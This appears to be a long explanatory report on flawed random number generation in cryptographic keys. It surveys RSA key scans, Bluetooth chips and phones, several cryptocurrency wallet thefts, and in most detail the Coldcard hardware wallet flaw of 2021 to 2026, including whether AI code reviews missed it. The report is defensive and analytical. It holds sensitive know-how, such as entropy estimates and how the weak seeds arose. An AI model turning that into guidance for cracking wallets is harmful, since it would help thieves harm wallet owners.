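| 2013 | SSH hosts with RSA keys | 31,111 (0.34%) | Heninger |
| 2024 | Email-signing keys | 855 (0.24%) | Böck |

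These rows cover different groups of keys, so they do not show a single trend. The 2024 figure also depends heavily on one company. Of the 855 records, 777 contained the same key, and most of those pointed to the mailing service Cakemail. The rules for email signing never require a new key, so Böck suspects that many organisations set one up around 2007 and never changed it.

Owners of network devices did even less than website operators. After the 2012 survey, the researchers told 37 manufacturers about weak RSA keys in their products. About half acknowledged the message, and five published a security advisory. The researchers had trouble reaching the right people because most companies gave no contact for security reports.

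Juniper, whose firewalls accounted for most of the shared primes in 2012, published advisories, but the number of its devices with weak keys rose for two more years. Hastings and colleagues saw weak Juniper keys at 34,000 internet addresses over the whole period. Only about 1,100 addresses changed from a weak key to a sound one, and about 1,200 changed the other way. Innominate, which makes security equipment for industry, also published an advisory, but only three of 561 addresses with weak keys changed permanently to sound ones.

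The largest drop came in April 2014, after the disclosure of Heartbleed, an unrelated and widely publicised flaw in OpenSSL. Nearly 30,000 Juniper devices disappeared from the scans, including more than 9,000 with weak keys. Juniper had said that the models with weak keys were not vulnerable to Heartbleed. Owners seem to have taken these devices offline or blocked outside connections to them, without replacing the weak keys.

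Software updates alone achieve little if customers keep their old weak keys, as many CompleteFTP customers apparently did. Trail of Bits compared old scans with the program's release dates and found that the number of servers with weak RSA keys stopped growing once the new code came out in March 2019. Fewer and fewer servers ran the faulty versions after that, but the share with weak keys levelled off. In May 2026 the developer released a version that checks for weak keys and tells the owner to replace them.

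### Surveys of chips and phones

Bluetooth chips use random numbers to set up encrypted connections, but those numbers never appear in a public list of keys. In *Firmware Insider* (2020), Tillmanns, Rohrbach and colleagues extracted the built-in software from 20 Broadcom and Cypress chips and worked out where each got its random numbers.

Sixteen chips had a hardware random number generator and a weak software fallback for when the hardware was unavailable. The fallback relied on values such as clock readings and radio reception, which a nearby attacker could partly predict or influence. One chip had only the weak software generator, and the three newest designs had no fallback.

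Most of these chips had the risky fallback but did not use it. The researchers confirmed that 14 of them had a hardware generator, and the nine generators they tested passed statistical tests. Broadcom denied that any device used the fallback. The researchers then found that the chip in the European Samsung Galaxy S8 and two related models, with sales of about 40 million, had no working hardware generator. An iPhone model had the same problem. Samsung and Apple released fixes in May 2020, nearly four years after the date on the Samsung chip's software.

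Google later ran a far larger survey without opening any devices. *DROIDCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) used Android's routine integrity checks to make about 600 million devices generate keys, sign and encrypt. The tests ran from March to May 2024, and each run took up to a second. The researchers sometimes supplied the private key, which let them calculate the nonces used in the resulting signatures.

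Moghimi and colleagues found 94 weak keys among about 505 million RSA keys and none among 526 million elliptic-curve keys. Google traced the weak RSA keys to a flaw it had already fixed, which has a 2022 entry in the public register, so those devices had presumably missed the update. The chipmaker Unisoc confirmed a separate flaw in the signatures from its latest security software. Obviously weak keys were extremely rare in phones, though the researchers could test only the public keys that devices generated, not the private ones.

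### Flaws that scans miss

Scans easily find very bad generators but hardly ever find moderately bad ones. If a generator can produce 2^b equally likely keys and researchers collect N of them, they should expect about N²/2^(b+1) matching pairs. Heninger's group identified about 47,000 Juniper devices of the affected type, and the table shows what a scan of that many keys would reveal at different levels of entropy.

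| Entropy of each key | Expected matching pairs among 47,000 keys |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1,050 |
| 30 bits | about 1 |
| 40 bits | about 0.001 |

With 40 bits of randomness, the scan would almost certainly find nothing, yet an attacker who knew about the flaw could quickly try every key. Researchers would need about 1.2 million keys from the same generator for a 50% chance of finding a match. A much worse flaw could go unnoticed in a product with only a few thousand users.

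The move away from RSA makes weak keys harder to find. Bäumer's team found that programmers increasingly choose elliptic-curve keys, which contain no primes for two devices to share. Researchers can still look for repeated keys and known weak sets, but they can't check for shared primes, the test that exposed most of the broken RSA keys. Google's finding of no weak elliptic-curve keys is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

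Many secrets have no public counterpart for a scan to collect, such as a wallet's recovery phrase or the keys that encrypt a laptop's disk. Scans also cannot reach devices on a private network. To find a weak random number generator in these cases, someone has to examine the software or the device itself, as Tillmanns and colleagues did with the Bluetooth chips.

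## Wallet flaws that came to light through theft

Some flaws in random number generation became public only because thieves exploited them. Many of the known examples are in cryptocurrency wallets, where a thief who guesses a key can take the money immediately and no bank can reverse the payment.

The theft also leaves a public record on the blockchain, a shared list of all the payments in a cryptocurrency. On most blockchains, anyone can see the amount, the time, and the sending and receiving addresses (roughly, account numbers), though not the owners' names. Investigators can therefore date a theft precisely, even years later, and find other wallets that paid the same recipient.

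### Android's random number generator

Every bitcoin payment in 2013 included an ECDSA signature that anyone could read. If a wallet signs two payments with the same key and the same nonce, anyone can calculate the private key from the two signatures. In August 2013 users of the Bitcointalk forum reported that thieves had taken about 55 bitcoins, then worth less than $6,000, from addresses whose signatures repeated a nonce.

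The victims had used wallet apps on Android phones. On 11 August bitcoin.org warned that any wallet generated by an Android app was at risk. Three days later Google confirmed that Android did not always initialise its random number generator properly. The wallet apps had asked the operating system for random numbers, as programmers are usually told to do, so a review of the apps alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

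Bitcoin users learned about the flaw in Android's random number generator from the thefts. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had described weaknesses in the generator at a conference earlier that year, but the thieves may have exploited different ones.

### Milk Sad

Libbitcoin Explorer is a command-line bitcoin tool that can generate seeds for new wallets. In versions 3.0.0 to 3.6.0, those seeds had at most 32 bits of entropy whatever length the user asked for, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-39910* (2023). That allows only about 4.3 billion different seeds. Distrust, a security company that helped uncover the flaw, explains in its *Milk Sad Disclosure* that the tool initialized its random number generator from the system time. The name "Milk Sad" comes from the first two words of a recovery phrase that the tool produced.

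Unchained reported that the discovery began when two people found that their bitcoin had disappeared in the same minute. The main theft took place on 12 July 2023 and the victims noticed it on 21 July, according to Honolulu Bit Devs' copy of *Milk Sad*, the discoverers' account. Volunteers, with Distrust's help, traced the theft to Libbitcoin Explorer and published the cause in early August, less than three weeks after the victims noticed it.

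Researchers often give a vendor months to fix a flaw before disclosing it, but thieves were already emptying these wallets, so secrecy would mainly have kept the owners uninformed. In *Update #1*, Reitter (2023) wrote that the team had published quickly to give victims an explanation and spare future users the same loss.

Libbitcoin's developers disputed that this was a vulnerability. As the discoverers understood it, the developers thought their documentation warned clearly enough against using the command for a real wallet. But an appendix to *Mastering Bitcoin*, a well-known handbook, had described making a wallet with it. A reviewer who relied on the developers' warning could have dismissed the flaw as harmless, because the danger came from how people used the tool.

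Accounts of the losses differ. Crypto News Australia's *Disappearance of $900K Puts Focus on Vintage Bitcoin Project Libbitcoin* reported that the thefts began in May and that one took 29.65 bitcoins, worth about $870,000. The Hacker News (2026) later wrote that thieves took millions in one sweep that July. The lower figure dates from the first days after disclosure, when investigators had identified fewer of the affected wallets.

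### Trust Wallet's two flaws

Trust Wallet is a popular wallet that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance bought in 2018. Between 14 and 23 November 2022, its browser extension generated weak recovery phrases because of a mistake in the company's open-source library. The Hacker News reports that an attacker could crack such a phrase in under a day. In this case a defender found the flaw first and reported it through a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who tell it about flaws.

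Even so, thieves took nearly $170,000 late in 2022, according to *Crypto wallet seeds crackable with gaming PC via this security flaw* (2023). In April 2023, the company told affected customers to move their money. The ten-day window suggests that the company repaired the code quickly, but wallets made in those ten days remained exposed for about five months. The published facts don't show whether the thieves found the flaw independently or noticed the repair in the public source code.

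Victims' reports led researchers to a second, older flaw in Trust Wallet. SECBIT's *Trust Wallet's Fomo3D Summer* (2024) describes how the researchers investigated a series of thefts and found that most of the victims said they used Trust Wallet. They suspected weak randomness, but expected the company to check its own software once enough users complained, and went back to other work. The Milk Sad disclosure prompted them to resume investigating, and in January 2024 they published a separate flaw that dated from 2018.

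The history of this second flaw shows how a public explanation of one theft can help people solve another. It also shows how easily people can abandon a good lead, since the researchers had suspected the right cause before putting the case aside.

### The LuBian mining pool

LuBian was a mining pool, a group whose members combine their computing power to earn new bitcoins and share the proceeds. On 28 December 2020, about 127,000 bitcoins, then worth about $3.5 billion, left its wallets. LuBian did not publicly announce the loss, but it sent small bitcoin payments with attached messages that asked for the coins back.

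The transfer attracted little attention until August 2025, when the blockchain analysis company Arkham Intelligence described it as the largest cryptocurrency theft to date. Arkham suggested that LuBian had generated its private keys in a way that made them guessable. The Milk Sad researchers also linked LuBian's wallets to a weak random number generator similar to the one in Libbitcoin Explorer.

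In October 2025 US prosecutors asked a court to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoins, which they tied to an alleged fraud by Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Cambodian company Prince Group. The coins were already in the government's custody, but the prosecutors did not explain how it had obtained the keys or establish publicly who had moved the coins in 2020.

Weak keys would explain how an outsider could have taken the coins, but an insider with a copy of the keys could have made the same transfers. If the weak-key explanation is right, someone exploited this flaw more than four and a half years before the public heard about it.

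### Ill Bloom

On 27 May 2026, someone took about $3.1 million from 431 wallets. Coinspect, a blockchain security company, disclosed the cause in July. Some wallet apps had generated recovery phrases with a weak random number generator. Coinspect named the flaw Ill Bloom after one of those phrases.

The wallets seemed to have little in common. They held money on several blockchains, and Coinspect did not yet name the apps that had made them. The Hacker News reports that the company recognised the thefts as a single operation because money from hundreds of unrelated wallets had gone to the same few addresses within hours. Coinspect then reproduced the attack, which gave it a list of weak wallets, whichever app had made them. By 30 June it had found 2,114 weak wallets that someone had used.

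In August Coinspect traced the phrases to a function in CryptoJS, a cryptographic library for JavaScript programs. NVD's *CVE-2026-71851 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that the function started from JavaScript's ordinary random numbers, which are not meant for secrets. A request for 128 bits of entropy produced an effective search space of about 2^39 possibilities, and a request for 256 bits produced about 2^47. A 24-word phrase therefore had only about 8 more bits of entropy than a 12-word phrase, when it should have had 128 more.

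CryptoJS had contained the weak generator since 2014, and its developers had already removed it twice. Antipov (2026) recounts in *От 2^128 до жалких 2^39* that versions 3.2.0 and 3.2.1 switched to secure random numbers. The developers restored the old code in version 3.3.0 because they thought the change would break too many programs that used the library. They removed it for good in version 4.0.0, in February 2020, but published a security advisory about it only on 5 August 2026.

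Version 3.2.0, the first attempt at a secure version, had its own defect. GitLab's *CVE-2020-36732* (2023) records that it produced more predictable numbers than necessary when it ran under Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser. By June 2023 there was already a public warning about random numbers in CryptoJS, though about a different mistake. The disclosure of Milk Sad two months later gave wallet developers another reason to check where their own random numbers came from.

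A competent reader could have seen from the source code that the old generator was unsuitable for keys. Finding out who had used it for keys was harder. CryptoJS has many other functions, and a program that includes the library is safe from this flaw if it gets its keys elsewhere. Coinspect found five affected apps by following payments between wallets, searching public code on GitHub, and reverse-engineering closed-source Android apps and browser extensions.

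Antipov identifies the five wallets as RRWallet, Milo, Bexo Wallet, NanChat and Bitcoin Libre. RRWallet and Milo have shut down and will not be fixed. Bitcoin Libre fixed the problem in 2024, two years before the thefts became known. Other wallets may have had the same flaw. Coinspect could not examine apps no longer in the app stores or old versions that vendors had since replaced, according to The Hacker News in *CryptoJS Weak RNG Behind $5.7 Million in Drains* (2026).

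### Who found Ill Bloom, and whether AI helped

The published accounts do not explain how the attackers found the weak generator. They could have read the CryptoJS source, examined one of the apps or followed up on the earlier wallet flaws. It is also unclear what first drew Coinspect's attention. The company was watching exposed wallets by 10 June, two weeks after the main theft, which suggests that its research began after the theft, though it may have begun earlier.

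Neither Coinspect's published answers to questions from The Hacker News nor Antipov's account mentions AI use on either side. Someone may still have used it, since thieves do not describe their methods and security companies often leave out their tools. But there is no positive evidence that AI found the flaw, and the timing, in a year when AI models were getting much better at finding flaws, is not enough to show that it did.

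Judging by the value of the wallets, attackers probably did not start exploiting the flaw on a large scale much before 2026. Coinspect calculated that the same set of wallets held $12.56 million at its peak in 2022, about four times what the thief took in May 2026. Most of the value had gone by then because prices fell, so a thief who understood the flaw in 2022 would have had a strong reason to strike that year. Small earlier thefts could still have gone unnoticed.

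### Warnings that arrived too late

Coinspect's discovery did not prevent a second round of thefts. Antipov reports that between 30 May and 13 July thieves took another $2.55 million from wallets linked to 522 compromised recovery phrases. This brought the total to at least $5.69 million. One account on the Tron blockchain lost $2.18 million of it in USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar.

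Coinspect had noticed on 10 June that the money was at risk. The attacker in the May sweep already had the owner's recovery phrase but had left the USDT behind on another blockchain. An address doesn't identify its owner, so Coinspect tried to reach the owner through exchanges that the address had dealt with, but the warning did not arrive in time. The company could have computed the key and moved the money itself, but decided against it because, as it told The Hacker News, "possessing the key no longer proves legitimate ownership".

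Vendors had the same difficulty. Bexo Wallet and NanChat released new versions, but owners still needed a new recovery phrase. Importing the old one into a hardware wallet, a small device that keeps keys off the owner's computer, did not help. Coinspect therefore offered a website where people could check their public addresses against a list of affected ones. The site helped only those who had heard about the flaw, and the list was incomplete, so an address missing from it could still be vulnerable. The Hacker News recommended making a new phrase on a hardware wallet, but this is safe only if the device's own generator is sound, and the generator in Coldcard's hardware wallet was flawed.

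The losses were very uneven. One bitcoin address lost more than $1.1 million in May, and it and the Tron account together made up over half of the total. The May attacker ignored accounts holding less than about $5. Thefts therefore reveal weak wallets that contain money, but give little indication of how many empty ones the same software made. SECBIT similarly cautioned that the Trust Wallet thief may have picked out valuable addresses and left other weak wallets alone.

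### What can be inferred from a blockchain

A blockchain shows where money went, but researchers have to infer who sent it and how they got the key. When many unrelated wallets pay one address within minutes, a single operator is the natural explanation. The cause is less certain, because a thief who copied recovery phrases from a company's server or infected many phones could produce the same pattern as one who guessed weak keys.

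Ratcliff (2026), in *Hack Track*, analysed such a case for the blockchain analysis company Merkle Science. Between 30 April and 1 May 2026, a script took more than $800,000 from hundreds of wallets on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Ratcliff argued that the speed and batching did not fit opportunistic phishing, in which victims fall for a trick one at a time. This argument is reasonable, but it does not show that the wallets had weak keys. The theft came less than four weeks before the Ill Bloom sweep, but the timing alone is no reason to connect the two.

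The evidence is much stronger when researchers can show that a particular program produces the stolen wallets' keys, as Coinspect and the Milk Sad team both did. A sound generator would almost never produce one of those keys by chance, so a match with hundreds of wallets leaves little doubt that the keys were weak. A match doesn't identify the thief or rule out that an owner also lost the recovery phrase in some other way.

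### How far ahead the thieves were

| Case | First reported loss | Public explanation | Reported losses | First sign for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | August 2013 | Within days of the forum reports | About 55 bitcoins | Theft |
| Milk Sad | May 2023 | August 2023 | $900,000 to several million | Theft |
| Trust Wallet extension | Late 2022 | April 2023 | Nearly $170,000 | Bug bounty report |
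| LuBian | December 2020 | August 2025 | About 127,000 bitcoins | Missing coins |
| Ill Bloom | May 2026 | July 2026 | At least $5.69 million | Probably theft |

In most of these cases, the public explanation came within about five months of the first known loss. Only the LuBian case suggests that someone knew of such a flaw for years, and the cause of that loss has only been inferred. The other thieves may have known of the flaws before their first thefts, but there is no record of how long before.

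These short gaps partly reflect how the thieves behaved. When thieves empty hundreds of wallets at once, the victims can compare notes, as the two Milk Sad victims did. Someone who emptied one wallet every few months would attract much less attention, because each victim would probably blame a phishing message or a lost phrase. But a thief who waits risks another thief finding the same flaw or the owners moving their money.

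The date of public disclosure therefore overstates how long nobody knew about a flaw. Some developers also knew well before they told the public. Trust Wallet had a report months before it told its customers, and the CryptoJS developers had replaced their weak generator six years before they issued an advisory. A flaw that only the developers understand still endangers wallet owners, because owners who don't know about it have no reason to move their money.

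## The Coldcard wallet flaw of 2021 to 2026

Coldcard is a hardware wallet for bitcoin, made by the Canadian company Coinkite. For more than five years its firmware, the software built into the device, generated seeds that were much easier to guess than Coinkite intended. Starting on 29 July 2026, thieves took almost 1,800 bitcoins, worth about $113 million, apparently by guessing those seeds. The source code was public the whole time, but at least 15 independent reviews missed the flaw, including one that used an AI tool weeks before the thefts.

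### How a software generator replaced the hardware one

Coldcard contains a hardware random number generator, and Coinkite meant every seed to come from it, with no software substitute. An improvement to another part of the firmware undid this in March 2021. Coinkite switched from its own code for elliptic-curve calculations to the library used by Bitcoin Core, the program that most of the bitcoin network runs on. It added a second library, called libNgU, to connect the new one to the rest of the firmware. During the same work, Coinkite's programmers changed the instruction that makes a new seed so that it took random numbers from libNgU instead of directly from Coinkite's own hardware code.

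libNgU gets random numbers by calling a function with a particular name, which some other part of the firmware has to supply. Coldcard's firmware includes MicroPython, a compact version of the Python programming language for small devices, and MicroPython has a function with that name. It comes in two versions. One reads the hardware generator, and the other is a simple software generator for jobs that need no secrecy. A setting determines which version goes into the finished program. Coinkite had set it to zero in the belief that this would leave out both, since the company had written its own hardware code. In fact, zero selects the software generator.

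If there was no hardware generator, a safeguard in libNgU should have stopped the build, the process that turns source code into a finished program. *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware*, an analysis by Block, a payments company that makes a competing wallet, explains that the safeguard checked whether the generator's setting existed but ignored its value. The setting existed and was zero, so the build finished without an error.

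As a precaution, libNgU was supposed to mix the hardware generator's output with that of its own software generator. According to Citadel21's *The Paranoid Wallet*, it instead mixed the output of two software generators, one of which started from the same published numbers on every Coldcard. The other took its starting value mainly from details of the device and its timing.

The hardware generator kept working, supplying random numbers for less important tasks. The developer who wrote its code later admitted not knowing that the firmware also contained a software generator. MicroPython's programmers had added the software generator in 2018 for ordinary purposes, and it was harmless until Coldcard's seeds came to depend on it.

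Dusty Daemon (2026) looked through the code's history in *When random.bytes() runs but doesn't work* and argued that programmers should keep each change small and explain it at length. That advice fits this case because the 2021 work affected both the elliptic-curve library and seed generation, and a reviewer concentrating on the new library could easily have skimmed the line about seeds.

Block dates the change to 1 March 2021 and the first firmware that contained it, version 4.0.0, to 17 March. Coinkite counts affected firmware from version 4.0.1, which its final report says was released on 29 March, according to CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026). Anyone who made a seed with version 4.0.0 would be wise to follow Block's list.

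### How weak the seeds were

Coinkite aimed for seeds with 128 bits of entropy. Its estimates of the actual entropy depend on the wallet model and the firmware installed when the owner created the seed.

| Model | Firmware that made the seed | Estimated search space |
|---|---|---|
| Mk1 | Any | Not affected |
| Mk2 and Mk3 | Up to 3.2.2 | Not affected |
| Mk2 and Mk3 | 4.0.1 to 4.1.9 (Block adds 4.0.0) | About 40 bits |
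| Mk4, Mk5 and Q | Any version before the repair | About 72 bits |

The newer models did better because Coinkite added another precaution in March 2022. When the device starts, the firmware mixes in values from two separate security chips. Coinkite's developers considered this a backup to a backup and did not know that the main source was missing.

At a billion guesses a second, trying every possibility would take about 18 minutes for 40 bits and about 150,000 years for 72 bits. Even a million computers working at that speed would need about eight weeks for 72 bits. Real attacks would be slower, because checking a wallet seed takes more work than a simple guess.

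The estimate for the newer models is also less certain of the two. CoinLab notes that nobody has independently established it, and Block warned that a figure of this size is an upper limit and that the real search space could be much smaller. Coinkite told owners of every affected model to replace their seeds.

Some owners had protected themselves without knowing about the flaw. Coldcard lets people add their own randomness by rolling dice when they make a seed, and Coinkite considers a seed safe if its owner added at least 50 fair and private rolls. One roll of a fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits of entropy, so 50 rolls have about 129, just over the target. A strong passphrase, an extra secret that the owner combines with the recovery phrase, also made theft harder, but the seed itself stayed weak.

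Some people divide control of their bitcoins among several devices, so that a payment needs more than one signature. Block pointed out that this does not help if all the devices have the same flaw. It also listed other secrets that came from the same generator, including single-key "paper wallets", passwords the Coldcard made for its owner, and temporary keys that protect data during copying. An owner who replaced only the main seed could have left other weak secrets in use.

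### The thefts

In the first wave, attackers moved 1,082.65 bitcoins, then worth about $70.2 million, from 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes, according to ThaiCERT's *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft* (2026). Wu Blockchain's *Coldcard's Five-Year Vulnerability* puts these transfers about 30 hours before Coinkite's first public warning.

Some accounts, including TRM Labs' *The Largest Hardware Wallet Exploit of 2026* (2026), date the start to 30 July. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, says the transfers took place on 29 July and owners noticed them the next day. Coinkite's final report also gives 29 July, and the 30-hour gap points to the same date.

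On 30 July Block's engineers saw reports from Coldcard users who had lost money. By the end of the day, they and other researchers had independently found the cause. Coinkite published its first advisory that evening. It covered only the Mk3, according to *'Funds may be at risk'* (2026) in The Block, a news site unrelated to the company Block. At that point the known loss was about 594.5 bitcoins from 500 addresses.

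Block sent Coinkite its own findings the same day and pointed out where they differed. Block's report listed the Mk2 and the three newer models as well as the Mk3. Coinkite released repaired firmware for all five of its release tracks on 31 July, and by 1 August its advice covered every affected model. In the meantime, a Mk4 owner who had read only the first advisory would have had no reason to act.

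More thefts followed. Most published totals come from Galaxy Research, part of the financial company Galaxy, which looked for transfers resembling the first wave. *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that figure on 3 August, the day Galaxy's Alex Thorn identified what looked like a fourth wave. A day later, the confirmed total was lower, according to *Por qué la IA no detectó un fallo que permitió robar* (Vanguardia, 2026).

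| Stage of the count | Bitcoins | Addresses | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First advisory, 30 July | About 594.5 | 500 | The Block |
| First wave | 1,082.65 | 1,196 | ThaiCERT |
| First three waves | 1,367.05 | 4,585 | Wu Blockchain |
| With a suspected fourth wave | About 1,816 | Over 5,200 | TRM Labs |
| Three confirmed waves and smaller incidents | 1,596 | About 7,300 | Vanguardia |
| Galaxy's later August estimate | 1,778.84 | Over 8,600 | CoinLab |

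The later count in Vanguardia has fewer bitcoins but more addresses than TRM Labs' count. Analysts may have decided that some large transfers were not thefts and found many smaller thefts. The totals are estimates that depend on which transfers the analysts counted as thefts.

About three-fifths of the bitcoin in Galaxy's latest total was stolen in the first 41 minutes, before Coinkite knew anything was wrong, so even an instant warning after that could have saved only the rest. The first wave took about 0.9 bitcoins per address, and later thefts took roughly a tenth of that per address on average, which would make sense if the first thief had picked out the richest wallets.

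### Which links are inferred

The flaw's existence is undisputed, since anyone can read the firmware's code, but the evidence connecting it to particular thefts is less direct. Galaxy linked the drained addresses to Coldcard by the pattern and timing of the transfers. ThaiCERT noted on 3 August that no public report had clearly matched a reconstructed seed to one of those addresses. The investigators of Milk Sad and Ill Bloom did have such matches. Block published quickly because thefts were under way, and said it had not fully tested whether the flaw was exploitable.

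The connection is still very likely. Many Coldcard owners reported losses at the same time, and researchers who went looking for a cause found one within a day. Coinkite accepts that attackers worked out the private keys from weak seeds, without touching the devices. It is uncertain whether every address in Galaxy's count belonged to a Coldcard owner.

The number of victims is uncertain too, because one person can have many addresses. CoinLab reports that by 18 November Coinkite had matched 300 support requests about losses to 242 customer accounts. This was about 0.2% of its estimated user base, which implies roughly 120,000 users. *Coldcard's $112 Million Bitcoin Flaw Hid for Five Years* (Faisal, 2026) gives 236 accounts. Coinkite does not hold its customers' keys or watch their balances, so it can count only the people who write in, and it believes the true number is higher.

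Investigators also disagree about how many thieves there were. TRM Labs thought the transaction patterns suggested several attackers, but did not name any. Bitcoin Magazine's *Hunting Down the Coldcard Hacker* says that the second wave, of about 76 bitcoins, resembled the first closely enough to be the work of the same person. It also quotes Clay Garrett, an engineering lead at Block, as saying that whoever carried out the first wave had used a paid account at a well-known blockchain-services provider to look up the addresses. The provider's records may therefore help identify someone.

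### Why at least 15 reviews missed it

Coinkite's final report, dated 23 November 2026 and published the next day, lists at least 15 independent reviews between 2021 and 2026 that missed the flaw. Faisal says these included two paid product reviews by outside companies and one AI-assisted audit.

The existing reviews confirmed that the finished firmware contained the code for the hardware generator, but not that the code for making seeds called it. To check that, a reviewer had to start at the instruction that makes a seed and follow each call through libNgU and MicroPython to the function that supplied the numbers.

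That path went through code that many reviewers would have considered outside their job. libNgU and MicroPython are submodules, separate projects whose code the firmware includes. Coinkite wrote that the flaw lay at the boundary between the two and that most internal and outside reviews concentrate on cryptographic and bitcoin-specific code. The company's own part of the firmware needed no correction, so a reviewer could have read all of it carefully and found nothing wrong with the generator.

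Fifteen failures to find the flaw are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that it was hard to find. If most of the reviewers skipped the same boundary, one more review of the same kind would have added little. The published summaries of the postmortem do not give the extent of each review. Coinkite has since published a page listing the known research, audits and advisories on its products, which should make this easier to check.

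The firmware's automatic checks also missed the flaw. According to Block, libNgU rejected a random number if it matched the previous one, and the wallet code rejected seeds with too few different values. A software generator easily passes both checks. The firmware then hashed the result, which added no entropy. Faisal reports that the faulty output was indistinguishable from sound output in statistical tests.

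CoinLab pointed out that open source code and reproducible builds had not exposed the flaw. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source and confirm that the result is identical to the official firmware. This guards against a manufacturer or an intruder secretly adding code to the firmware. This flaw was in the published source and its settings, so an independent build would have reproduced it.

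A tester could have exposed the flaw with a different experiment, by building firmware in which the hardware generator always returned the same number. If seeds came from that generator, every new seed made under the same conditions would have been identical, but on the flawed firmware the seeds would have kept changing. The test requires no knowledge of cryptography, but a tester would need to doubt that the hardware generator was in use, and nobody seems to have doubted it.

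### The new check and the move to new seeds

Coinkite's emergency repair added a check to the firmware build. The build now leaves out MicroPython's software random number generator, and it stops with an error unless the random number function comes from the code written for Coldcard's hardware. Unlike the old safeguard, the new check examines the compiled pieces of the program, where the mistake had its effect, rather than the settings.

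This check should prevent a repeat of the same accident, but if a later change made the seed code call some other function, the correct one could still be present and the build would still succeed. Coinkite has since changed the device to combine input from the owner with three hardware sources when it creates a seed, and to run additional checks when it starts. Losing one source should no longer compromise the seed, provided the code actually uses the others.

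Keylabs, an outside security company, examined four versions of the repaired firmware and confirmed on 15 October that the flaw was gone. Faisal says these versions were for the Mk5 and the Q, so the review apparently did not cover the Mk2 and Mk3, whose old seeds were the weakest.

Coinkite told owners to install the new firmware, make a completely new seed, write down and verify the backup, send a small test payment, and only then move the remaining money. It also told them to keep the old backup until they had confirmed that everything had arrived.

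Moving money hastily was risky too, because a Coldcard opens a valid wallet for any passphrase, even a mistyped one. An owner who made a typing error could send money to a wallet that they could not find again. People who had copied a weak seed to another company's device also had to move their money, even if they no longer owned a Coldcard. At the end of November, CoinLab wrote that owners who had not yet moved their money were still at risk.

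### What AI reviews found before and after the thefts

In its first technical account of the flaw, Coinkite wrote that it had reviewed its code a few weeks earlier with one of the best available AI models, which it did not name. The review had found neither this flaw nor anything else serious.

A second AI review, apparently separate, is a little better documented. Faisal reports that Rob Hamilton, an independent researcher, examined the firmware in May and June 2026 with the Cybersecurity Harness, an OpenAI tool for security work. The tool flagged 85 potential issues but not the weak seeds. The summaries do not include how many of the 85 were real. Someone had to read them all to find out, and that work could easily have made the review seem thorough.

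Coinkite says in *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation* that it tested its code again after the thefts with newer models (Kimi K3, Claude Fable and Codex 5.6) and that none of them caught the flaw. It recommends that other companies test their AI tools specifically on build settings and the boundaries between submodules.

These results are hard to interpret because Coinkite did not describe its method. The flaw depended on how libNgU, MicroPython and one setting interacted, so a model that received only Coinkite's own files could not have confirmed it. The results also depend on whether the model could build the firmware and examine it, what instructions it had, and how many times Coinkite ran each test. Coinkite also had an interest in the outcome, because it faces a class action in Ontario and the flaw looks more excusable if the best AI models also miss it.

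The number of runs matters especially because a language model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose each of the three models had a one-in-five chance of finding the flaw in a single run. All three would then miss it about half the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51, but ten independent runs of one model would find it about 89% of the time. A model that failed in a single run could therefore still be quite useful to someone who runs it repeatedly and can check the false alarms.

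Success after disclosure is equally hard to judge. Bitcoin Optech reported that developers quickly reproduced the attack with the help of leading AI models, but by then they knew that Coldcard's seeds were weak. With that hint, a model only has to check the path from the generator to the seed, which is a small part of the firmware. Block's engineers had the same advantage, as did Gutmann with the GnuPG flaw.

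A fair retest would use the firmware from before the thefts, with all its submodules, and a model whose training data ended before the disclosure. The testers would ask the model to find security flaws in general, without mentioning random numbers. They would also have to report every run, including the failures, and count the false alarms. Otherwise, a quick success may only show that the model's training data included reports of the flaw or that the user's prompt hinted at where to look.

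With those reservations, the two reviews from before the thefts are the most informative, because nobody involved knew what there was to find. Both missed a flaw that a competent person could have understood from the source code. Two attempts are too few to estimate how often AI review would succeed, but they show that a clean result from a good model was no reason to trust Coldcard's seeds.

### Whether the thieves used AI

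On the day it learned of the flaw, Coinkite wrote that it had to assume someone had used AI to search old versions of its public code. It added that attackers and defenders had the same tools, but that AI had "only helped the bad guys". Coinkite knew firsthand that its own review had failed, but its claim that the thieves had used AI was a guess made within hours of learning of the flaw.

The postmortem is more cautious about whether the thieves used AI. CoinLab says that it offers no evidence they did, and that it describes both who they were and how they found the flaw as unknown. According to Faisal, the postmortem does mention that the first thefts came two days after the release of Kimi K3's weights, the files that let anyone run the model on their own computers. It calls the use of AI by the attackers "a plausible hypothesis, not an attribution".

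The timing is weak evidence that the theft involved Kimi K3. Two days is very little time to find the flaw, work out how to exploit it, search for weak wallets and prepare to empty more than a thousand addresses. Developers released strong models so often in 2026 that a theft on almost any date would have come soon after a release. Kimi K3 also missed the flaw in Coinkite's test, though this is weak evidence without details of the test. Running a model privately would still have suited a thief, because it leaves no record with an AI company and no company can cut off access.

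The thieves could have found the flaw in other ways. The code had been public for five years, and a patient human reader could have traced the path that the reviewers did not trace. Coinspect's disclosure of Ill Bloom the same month may have prompted people to check other wallets' random number generators. The thieves may also have used an older AI model, or one that found the flaw on the tenth attempt.

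AI may well have played a larger part in the later waves. Once Coinkite and Block had published the cause, a thief no longer needed to find the flaw, and Bitcoin Optech's report shows that AI could speed up the remaining work. TRM Labs suspects there were several attackers, which would fit this but does not show what tools they used.

The blockchain-services provider's records could show whether the person behind the first wave was already looking up Coldcard addresses before 27 July. If they were, the public release of Kimi K3 cannot have led to the discovery.

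## How long such flaws last and how many may remain

Coldcard's weak seeds were discovered five years and four months after the first flawed firmware was released, a fairly typical delay. The table lists eleven flaws from the earlier sections. It omits the Android, Milk Sad and LuBian flaws because their release dates are uncertain.

| Flaw | First released | Disclosed | Detection lag | Found by |
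|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Wallet extension | November 2022 | April 2023 | 5 months | Bug bounty hunter |
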